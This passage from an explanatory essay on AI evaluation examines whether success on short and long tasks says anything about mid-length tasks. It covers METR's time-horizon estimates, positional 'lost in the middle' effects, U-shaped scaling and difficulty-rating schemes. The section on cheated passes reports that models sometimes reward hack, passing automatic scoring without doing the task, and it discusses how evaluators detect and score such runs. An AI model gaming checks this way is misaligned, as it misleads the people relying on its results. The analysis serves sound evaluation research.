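|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| All results under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
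| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Noise correction and private tasks only | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR tried about a dozen ways of drawing the curve. Some kept the logistic but gave all models the same slope, or capped success at 99.5 percent to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Others used different formulas, including the Cauchy sigmoid from the three-curve example. The rest, including isotonic regression and a rolling average, assumed no formula. Across these methods, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of method. The spread is much smaller than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so the choice of curve cannot account for the progress between them.

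To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the model's other results, and scored its predictions for the removed family. The shared-slope logistic did best on both measures of error, but most of the other logistic versions, a Weibull curve and one form of local regression did about as well. The shared-slope logistic gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30 percent below the standard estimate of 12 hours, which is a good reason to treat the standard estimate as on the high side.

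This test is less demanding than the gap splits that researchers use on neural networks. When METR leaves out one family, tasks of similar length from other families usually remain, so the curve seldom has to span a range with no tasks. Leaving out every task between 1 and 4 hours would better test whether results on shorter and longer tasks predict results in the middle.

A handful of long tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. About 15 percent of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40 percent. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always solved one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50 percent to 86–100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public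 tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. A few more or fewer problems of this kind in the suite would have changed the headline estimate by several hours.

### Errors in the task lengths themselves

METR's measurements of task length are rough. By the note's estimate, 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. A task guessed to take 2 hours could easily take a skilled person anywhere from 30 minutes to 8 hours. Some tasks recorded in a thinly tested range therefore belong outside it, and others that should be counted there are recorded elsewhere.

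Errors in the recorded task times do not cancel out at the long end, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. A model that passes them therefore gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. When METR capped every length at 8 hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent. METR also tried adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring how much the horizon grew, and projecting the relationship backwards to no noise, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent. METR puts little trust in that exact figure, because the projection is an extrapolation, and says the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60 percent.

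Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers working on unrealistic tasks. METR concedes part of this. Its contractors know less about a task's background than someone who does similar work in their job, so its times are probably too long, and top engineers would be faster than the contractors. If all the times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the order of tasks is unaffected. An error mostly in the times for long tasks is more serious because it changes the shape of the curve, and METR guessed most of those times.

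### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

People disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short partly because "80%" can mean two things. It can mean the average success rate across all tasks of a given length (the marginal rate), which is what METR's curve estimates, or the chance of success on a task of middling difficulty at that length.

A model's average success rate at a given task length can differ from its success rate on a typical task of that length, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new estimates, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. At the 50% horizon, the easy and hard tasks balance, so the average and typical rates agree, but at shorter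 lengths they differ. If a model always passes eight out of ten 70-minute tasks and always fails the other two, its average rate is 80%, but its rate on a typical task is 100%.

To see how large the difference could be, suppose the log-odds of success on a particular task are

b(ln h − ln t) + u,

where b is the slope for a typical task and u is how much easier the task is than others of its length. Let u follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.5, which is wide enough to reproduce GPT-5's three thirds. If tasks varied this much for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 80 percent at 70 minutes would be consistent with a typical task staying above 80 percent until about 6 hours. The two figures would describe the same results.

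A client who plans to give the model a mix of tasks should use the average, since the mix will include hard ones. The longer figure is relevant only to someone who can tell in advance that a task isn't one of the hard ones. People often can't, because a task's description may not show what makes it hard for a model.

Another weakness of METR's 80% horizons is that better results on long tasks can lower them. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so flattening it to match results on long tasks also flattens it for short ones. In METR's original estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (289 minutes against 173) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32). METR's essay favors a spline that can only fall, but says there were too few tasks to fit one. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each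 range of lengths, more than the entire suite had.

### When the failing end disappears

To "bracket" a model's ability, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) puts it in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR needs easy tasks that the model can do and hard ones that it can't. By 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 66 hours, and the upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the suite had so few very long tasks and the human times for many of them were guesses.

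The two groups of tasks in the running example show how quickly an estimate becomes unreliable when the agent's success rate on 4-minute tasks stays at 90 percent and only the number of long tasks it passes, out of 20, changes.

| Long tasks passed, out of 20 | Where the logistic curve crosses 50% |
|---|---|
| 4 | 93 minutes |
| 8 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 11 hours |
| 12 | 36 hours |
| 14 | 284 hours |
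| 16 | about 73,000 hours |

With up to 10 passes, the curve crosses 50 percent inside the tested range, and the long group sets an upper limit on the estimate. With 12 or more, any crossing is beyond every test, so the same calculation becomes an extrapolation instead of an interpolation. Going from 12 passes to 14 multiplies the horizon by eight, and at 16 it reaches decades of full-time work. At 18 passes the rates at the two ends are equal, and the curve never reaches 50 percent. Monotonicity still implies that the horizon is at least about 11 hours, apart from sampling error, but it sets no upper limit.

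METR passed that point with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. On May 8, 2026, it added an early version of the model to the web page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In June, METR said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. For models like these, the safest conclusion is that the horizon is at least as long as the lengths at which the suite still has a reasonable number of tasks.

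The same difficulty arises in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while its predecessor GPT-5.5 did so on 4, and the S-shaped curve fitted less well as a result. These tasks are much shorter than METR's, so the difficulty comes from the lack of failures, not from task length.

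### Passes that the model obtained by cheating

Near the longest tasks in a suite, the horizon also depends on how evaluators score cheating. Models sometimes satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

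Suppose the agent in the table passed 8 of the 20 long tasks, but cheated on 4 of those 8. Its horizon is 5 hours if the cheats count as passes, 93 minutes if they count as failures, and about 2 hours if they are left out, which leaves 4 passes in 16. The right choice depends on whether the agent could have done those tasks without cheating, and we can't tell that from the cheated attempts. Counting them as failures is reasonable for a client who wants the work done, though it may understate the ability of an agent that took a shortcut on tasks it could have done.

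The effect grows as agents fail fewer of the longest tasks. For an agent with 14 passes, reclassifying two of them as failures would cut the horizon from 284 hours to 36 hours. Cheating on short tasks matters less, because most of those attempts would have succeeded without it.

### The update of November 2026

METR is adding harder tasks to fill in the missing upper end. On November 20, 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a report in MIT Technology Review that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026)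 reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Both accounts are second-hand, but the longer tasks address the right problem. If models fail enough of them, the crossing will again fall between tested lengths. The human times are still a weak point because the new lengths are mostly estimates. If these are as rough as METR's earlier guesses, a task labelled 40 hours could well take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

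Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment that a program cannot easily check, whereas METR's earlier tasks all had automatic scoring. A week-long horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore poor evidence about performance on a 2-hour task that requires such judgment, even though 2 hours is well inside the tested range.

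## Why can an AI system do well at both ends and badly in between?

The models METR tested mostly do worse as tasks get longer. Their success rate is uncertain at lengths with few test tasks, but there is little reason to expect a dip there. On other axes, researchers have tested the middle and found that systems do worse there than at both ends. The clearest example is where a fact sits in a long text. People also cite work on difficulty and on model size, but neither clearly shows a system that succeeds at both ends and fails between them.

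### Facts in the middle of a long text

The best-known results come from models that are now several years old. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages and with none.

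| Position of the useful passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| No passages at all | 56.1 | 48.3 | 35.0 |

Suppose an evaluator had tested GPT-3.5-Turbo only with the useful passage first or last. Monotonicity and convexity would each have implied an accuracy of at least 63.2 percent at every position in between. Its actual accuracy with the passage in tenth position was more than 9 points lower, and the sampling error with 2,655 questions is only about one point. The model did slightly worse there than with no passages at all, even though one of the passages contained the answer.

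Of the other two models, Claude-1.3 dipped by only about 4 points, and LongChat-13B mostly just declined from the first position onwards.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's dip would have been easy to find, unlike the hidden run of failures in the impossibility proof. Its accuracy fell by almost 19 points between the first and fifth positions and stayed low until at least the fifteenth, so a test at any of the three inner positions would have revealed the dip. But an evaluator who assumed that accuracy would be similar at the first and fifth positions because they are close together would have been badly wrong.

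### Why the ends have an advantage

Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples that begin with an instruction, which might teach it to favour the start of its input. Liu and colleagues tested this with MPT-30B and found that performance dipped in the middle both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was not the main cause.

Another possible cause is the direction in which models process text. In most language models, each token (a word or part of a word) can draw only on the tokens before it. Flan-UL2 also has a component that processes the whole input in both directions. On inputs no longer than those in its training, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. On longer inputs, its accuracy also dipped in the middle.

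Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that one-directional reading favours both ends before a model has had any training. An invented example with four tokens and two layers shows how this can happen. In each layer, suppose every token takes half of its new content from itself and half from the average of all tokens up to and including it. After two layers, the content of the last token, from which the model produces its answer, comes from the four original tokens in these shares:

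| First token | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The first token has a strong influence because every later token's average includes it, so its content reaches the end by many routes, and the last token does because it keeps half of its own content at each layer. Chowdhury calculates that the middle's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(H − 1)! in a network with H layers, which is 1 in 362,880 for ten layers. He presents this as a starting point that training may overcome.

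Training can overcome poor recall of the middle, at least in small models. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last one to seven nouns. Models trained only on the first task recalled almost everything, including the middle, even though they process text in one direction. Those trained only on the second did best on the nouns nearest the end.

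When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on both tasks at once, a dip appeared in their recall of whole lists. Recall of early and late nouns depended on partly different mechanisms. Many language models have attention sinks, which are positions at the start of the input that attract a lot of attention regardless of content. Disrupting these sinks removed the models' advantage at the start and damaged their recall of whole lists, but did not affect their recall of the last few nouns.

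This is good evidence that mixing training tasks can cause a dip, because the researchers changed the tasks and kept the model design the same. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and a larger one, Llama 3.2 1B, still recalled whole lists almost perfectly after training on both tasks.

Results from a much larger model also point to training as a cause. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long texts. At first, the model gave the right answer an especially low probability when the relevant fact lay 30 to 80 percent of the way through an input of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank substantially with more training.

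### Do models from 2025 and 2026 still have the dip?

On some tasks, some AI systems use facts at the start and end of a long input well and facts in the middle badly. This pattern had already become less regular when *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models of that time generally did best with facts near the end, and they often used facts in the middle better than facts at the start.

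Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested twelve models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports. The models were best at answering questions about details and writing missing paragraphs when the relevant text was near the beginning or end, and worst when it was in the middle. But when they had to pick a missing sentence from several options, most did best in the middle.

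Li and colleagues do not take that peak as a sign of good understanding. Average accuracy on the sentence task was only 21 percent, and the models seemed to choose sentences that repeated nearby names and dates. That approach works better in the middle of a report, where sentences tend to state concrete facts, than at the ends, where many sentences sound alike. The same documents can therefore produce a dip on one task and a peak on another.

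An apparent effect of position can also be an effect of distance from the instructions. In the sentence task, the instructions came after the document. When the researchers moved them to the beginning or middle, accuracy rose for blanks near them and fell for blanks further away.

The surrounding text matters at least as much. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a long input. They filled the rest with other problems with solutions, problems without solutions, or ordinary prose. The table shows how four recent models did on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem at the end, each model solved between 96 and 100 percent.

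| Model | In the middle, among solved problems | In the middle, among unanswered problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 90% | 44% |

New models have made real progress on the version of the test in the left-hand column, where the other problems come with answers. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems, the older MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent at the end and 8 percent in the middle, while its successor solved 100 and 68 percent. But all four new models still did much worse in the middle when the other problems had no answers, so the left-hand column alone could make the problem look closer to solved than it is.

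The models often seem to have answered the wrong problem. In an earlier group of five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 percent for problems at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy for problems placed there.

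These results show that performance can be worse when the problem is in the middle than at the end. They do not show that the middle is worse than both ends, because the researchers never put the problem at the start. The researchers used 50 problems per condition, enough to detect the large drops but not small ones. They also concede that confusion with nearby questions might explain the apparent effect of position.

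*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) likewise reports, in its review of earlier work, that positional bias varies with the model, the length of the input and the task. In one study it describes, the bias was marginal in a practical search setting, where distracting passages could also occupy the favoured positions at the ends. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a dip found on one kind of long-text task, or the absence of one, will hold for another.

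### Errors on easy questions beside success on hard ones

On difficulty, the usual reference is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* study of older models by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. They ordered questions by how hard people find them. The models generally did better on easier questions, but they made errors in every range of difficulty, getting some easy questions wrong and some very hard ones right.

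This is evidence that a system can fail some tasks and succeed at harder ones, but it doesn't show that the average success rate ever rises with difficulty, as it would after a dip in the middle. A system with success rates of 90, 60 and 20 percent on easy, medium and hard questions would make errors at every level and get some hard questions right, even though its success rate falls at each step.

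Burden imagines Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beating a world champion but losing to an amateur, whom people would expect to be the easier opponent. This would be a dip in the middle only if the computer also beat complete beginners and lost mainly to intermediate players.

Recent models still make errors on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed some of METR's shortest tasks although it could do some very long ones. Leading models can find one fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens almost every time. But *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27 percent of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four letters.

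The model had to answer that question without writing out any reasoning first. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63 to 94 percent on a set of similar questions. Without it, the larger Qwen models had a real dip on lists of 20 letters, because they often failed when they had to count back from the end to a letter in the middle. Reasoning removed much of it. An evaluator who tests a model without reasoning may therefore find a weakness that users would rarely see with reasoning turned on.

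Whether a dip appears can depend on whose results are used to measure difficulty. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues calculated difficulty scores for six sets of problems, using people's results for three sets and the results of thousands of language models for the other three. If every model does badly on tasks that people find moderately hard, a chart ordered by human difficulty will have a dip. If the chart is ordered by the models' own results instead, those tasks move to the hard end and the dip disappears.

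### Medium-sized models that do worse than small ones

Developers often release a model in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). An evaluator who has tested a small and a large version may want to infer how the version between them will do. Here the model's size varies and the task stays the same.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* that inferring performance in the middle from results at both ends can fail. They took eleven tasks on which larger models had tended to do worse than smaller ones and added results from much larger models. On six of the tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again. These results are also old, from models of 2022 and earlier.

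The researchers propose that such a task contains a distractor task, which is easier than the real one and leads to wrong answers. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task but not the real one. Large models can do both and identify the one required.

Questions with the word "not" are a good example. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let k be the chance that a model would answer correctly if the "not" were missing, and let q be the chance that it takes the "not" into account. A model can be right in two ways. It may know the answer and notice the "not", or it may get both wrong, so that the errors cancel out. Its success rate is

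qk + (1 − q)(1 − k) = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)(k − 1/2).

If a model overlooks the "not" more than half the time, q − 1/2 in the second form is negative, so every gain in knowledge lowers the model's success rate. The values in the table are invented.

| Model | Knows the plain answer (k) | Notices the "not" (q) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

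Neither ability gets worse as the models grow, but the success rate still dips. So an evaluator with good reason to think that every underlying skill improves with size still cannot assume that scores do too. From the small and large models' scores alone, they would have expected the medium model to score between 50 and 90.5 percent.

The small model isn't succeeding, though, because guessing between two possible answers would also score about 50 percent. An evaluator should compare the smaller model's score with chance before using it as one end of a bracket. They should also check whether partly understanding the task leads to one particular wrong answer. If it doesn't lead to any answer, a medium-sized model is more likely to score near chance than below it.

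U-shaped results are probably uncommon on ordinary tasks. The eleven tasks came from a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, so six out of eleven is weak evidence of how often the pattern occurs elsewhere. A recent counting test did not show the pattern. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 models how many items a list contained, versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters were right 78, 96 and 100 percent of the time. The middle version scored between the other two, as their results would have suggested. But counting a short list offers no obvious distractor task, so this result does not show that newer models avoid being misled by one.

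The inference also requires the siblings to differ mainly in size. If the developer trained the medium version on different data, results from the other two may predict its performance poorly, even on a task with no distractor.

### Different sources of success at each end

An agent that does well on short and long tasks may succeed for a different reason at each end. It might have memorised the answers to many short tasks, which often resemble published exercises. Its developer might also have trained it heavily on one kind of long project. Neither would necessarily help with a 2-hour task.

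Let m be the chance that memory is enough for a task of a given length, and t the chance that practice on long projects is enough. If the two are independent, the agent fails only when both fall short, so its success rate is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − t).

The next table gives invented values that produce matching results at both ends. Its last row adds a general skill that is enough for 80 percent of tasks at every length.

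| | 4 minutes | 2 hours | 11 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is enough | 93% | 10% | 0% |
| Practice on long projects is enough | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Success from these two sources | 94% | 37% | 90% |
| Success with a general skill as well | 99% | 87% | 98% |

Memory helps less as tasks get longer, and practice on long projects helps more. Each effect changes in only one direction, but together they produce a deep dip in performance on medium-length tasks. The dip is much shallower for an agent with the general skill. An evaluator who tested only 40 short tasks and 20 long ones would struggle to tell the two agents apart, because both pass nearly all of them.

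The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from experiments on lists of nouns. Salvatore and colleagues created a dip by combining two kinds of training, then weakened one end without affecting the other. The distractor account is similar, because the small model's score comes from guessing and the large model's from skill. Different sources might also explain the long-text results in current models, but so might confusion with nearby text or distance from the instructions.

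There is only weak evidence that agents do well on short and long tasks but worse on those in between. Claude Opus 4.6's reliance on a few optimisation problems in METR's suite suggests that success on long tasks can depend heavily on one kind of problem, but those results don't show that the model did worse at intermediate lengths.

Fithian's analysis of METR's data is some evidence against a general dip in performance on mid-length tasks. If models commonly did worst on those tasks, difficulty for AI would rise and then fall as tasks got longer. His curve instead levels off for a stretch and then rises again. But the curve combines many models, so it could hide a dip in one of them.

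An evaluator can investigate the sources of success at each end without training or altering a model. They could change the details of the short tasks so that a memorised answer would be wrong, and replace the long projects with unfamiliar kinds of project of the same length. If the success rate drops sharply at either end, the original results depended on something narrow and are a poor basis for a conclusion about the middle. If it stays about the same, it is more likely that the agent has a general skill, though it could still lack something that only 2-hour tasks require.

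### When the middle behaves like the ends

Dips are far from universal, even on the axis where researchers have found the most. Liu and colleagues also gave their models a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect wherever the pair appeared, but the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position with 300 pairs. It got every answer right when the researchers stated the identifier before the list as well as after it.

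The repetition probably helped because the model already had its search target as it processed the text. But repetition hardly changed the dip on the Wikipedia questions, where a model has to identify which passage answers the question instead of finding an exact match.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) examined why models obey a smaller share of their instructions when they receive more of them. In lists of ten, it found no consistent pattern by position, and models generally followed the middle instructions as well as the first and last. A dip in the middle could have explained the decline, because a longer list has more instructions there.

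The type of surrounding text also made a large difference in the tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues. When the mathematics problem was in the middle of ordinary prose, three of the five older models scored within 4 points of their score with it at the end, at every length up to 64,000 tokens. One of them, MiMo-v2-Flash, had dropped by 88 points when the surrounding text was solved problems.

In these cases, the model could easily tell which part of the input mattered, and the middle required the same skill as the ends. That may be why there was no dip, but it cannot explain every result, because Liu and colleagues still found a dip when the other passages were about random subjects, which should have made the useful passage stand out.

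## Can better measures of difficulty and better-placed tests close the gap?

The time a task takes a human leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI agent. An evaluator can describe tasks in more detail to see which tested tasks a 2-hour task resembles, and can also run tests inside the gap. Better descriptions are most useful for deciding which tests to run, and are a poor replacement for running them.

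### Rating tasks on 18 scales

The most developed system for describing tasks is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rate the demands of each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, five cover branches of knowledge, and one rates how unusual the question is. The last, "volume", rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so METR's axis is close to just one of the 18 scales. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

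GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using written instructions with three example questions for each level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a success curve for each model on each scale. For level 3 in natural science, for example, they used only questions rated 3 for natural science and no higher than 3 for anything else, so that no other demand dominated. They fitted a logistic curve to the success rates and defined each model's ability as the level where its curve crosses 50 percent. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions.

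An ability score is the same kind of estimate as a time horizon and has some of the same weaknesses. The fitting procedure assumes that success has fallen to zero by level 20 and gives that assumption half of the total weight, so the curves always fall. They would not show a dip at a middle level even if the results contained one. Some models also have ability scores above 5, the highest level that the ratings distinguish, so those scores are extrapolations.

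### Between the ends on one scale, beyond them on another

A supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026), gives a simple formula for combining the scales. If a model's ability on a scale is a and the task's demand is d, the chance that the model copes with that demand is

1 / (1 + exp(d − a)).

In one version of the formula, the predicted success rate is the geometric mean of these chances and a term for guessing. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and a low number lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

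Suppose the evaluator's agent has an ability of 3 at identifying relevant information and 5 at logical reasoning. The table gives invented demands for three tasks and the success rates calculated from the formula without its guessing term.

| Human time | Identifying relevant information | Logical reasoning | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1 | 2 | 92% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 3 | 49% |
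| 11 hours | 2 | 4 | 73% |

The 2-hour task lies between the others in length and in logical reasoning, but it requires more skill at identifying relevant information than either of them, so it is outside the convex hull of the tested tasks. In this example, success always falls as either demand rises, so monotonicity holds on both scales. Monotonicity fails for human time because the longest task isn't the most demanding on every scale.

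An evaluator who had tested only the short and long tasks could not have made this prediction. Neither group of tasks has a demand above 2 for identifying relevant information, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent copes with a demand of 4. The evaluator could test this with short tasks, such as asking the agent which of 500 files contains the setting that causes an error. That would be much quicker than running 2-hour tasks, but it assumes that the agent can search just as well in the middle of a longer job.

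Testing every combination of demands is impossible, because six levels on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations, and many of them are rare in real questions. An evaluator can still check whether any demand is higher in the client's tasks than in all the tested ones.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also trained a predictor for each model, using the 18 demands and the guessing rating to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

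The next table gives average scores across the models, weighted toward the stronger ones. In the last two columns, the predictor had seen no questions from the task or benchmark it was tested on.

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 6 most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
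| GPT-4o's single rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The detailed ratings' advantage over a single rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on withheld benchmarks, which are more like the evaluator's problem. The predictor's accuracy also drops more for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the score drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Most current agents are reasoning models, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the method would work for them.

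Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and contain few very hard questions. The researchers expect more varied questions to bring accuracy on new benchmarks up to the level for familiar ones, but they have not tested this.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

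The predicted success rates were accurate on average, typically differing from the share of questions answered correctly by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on withheld benchmarks. This is encouraging for a client who wants a success rate for a whole type of task. But all 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions were text problems rather than long agent tasks.

### One difficulty number for every task

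Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describe each task by a single difficulty that they calculate from models' results. They assume that a model with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted a, b and θ together to results on METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks, although only 51 percent of the possible pairs of model and task had a result.

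On METR's tasks, the calculated difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81 percent of the variation. Each one-unit rise in difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. At that rate, a 2-hour task is about 4.2 units harder than a 4-minute task and 2.1 units easier than an 11-hour one.

The same conversion can estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. Liu and colleagues checked it on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests with recorded human times. They found that 92 percent of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time, which is more accurate than METR estimates its researchers' guesses to be. But they left out every contest that no model had solved, because the method cannot measure the difficulty of a task that all models fail. It therefore works worst on the longest tasks, where human times are most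 expensive to collect.

BRIDGE also gives shorter horizons than METR for the best models of 2025. It puts the strongest model at about 2 hours and ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 was nearly 5 hours. The two methods agree much better on the rate of progress, and BRIDGE estimates that horizons double about every 6 months.

A more basic problem for bracketing inferences is that BRIDGE, like any difficulty scale built from models' own results, can hide a dip in performance. If every model passed a certain kind of 2-hour task only as often as a typical 8-hour task, BRIDGE would estimate that the 2-hour task takes a person 8 hours.

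### Are several features better?

Some evaluators argued in 2026 for recording several features of each task, because they doubted that human time accounts for almost everything that makes a task difficult. If it did, any set of 2-hour tasks would give much the same success rate. Their reason for doubt was that test suites contain few fuzzy tasks, in which it is unclear what to do or how to judge the result. If agents do worse on fuzzy tasks, the measured success rates will overstate, at every task length, how often agents would succeed at a client's ordinary work.

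The proposed portfolio includes the time a person needs with AI help, the value of the result, and how much guidance a person gave the AI. Its advocates would make the combined cost of human and AI labour the main measure. People who will spend days on a programming task without AI are increasingly hard to find, and measuring cost lets people work as they normally would, with AI. But AI labour gets cheaper, so the same task costs less each year, and evaluators would need separate sets of tasks for different dates. A list of eight features is also harder to interpret than a length in hours.

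A plausible feature can still be useless for predicting difficulty. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, records what clients paid for each job, but that price had little relation to how difficult the job was for AI.

A search for useful features in METR's own tasks also found very little. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each task's environment and answer about 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent could easily check its score and whether the task resembled common training material. The researcher then tested whether the answers explained why four recent models did better or worse on a task than METR's curve predicted from its length. The three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the unexpected direction. The only feature to reach statistical significance was whether an agent could solve the task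 by combining approaches it already knew, and it barely did so, on one of three measures.

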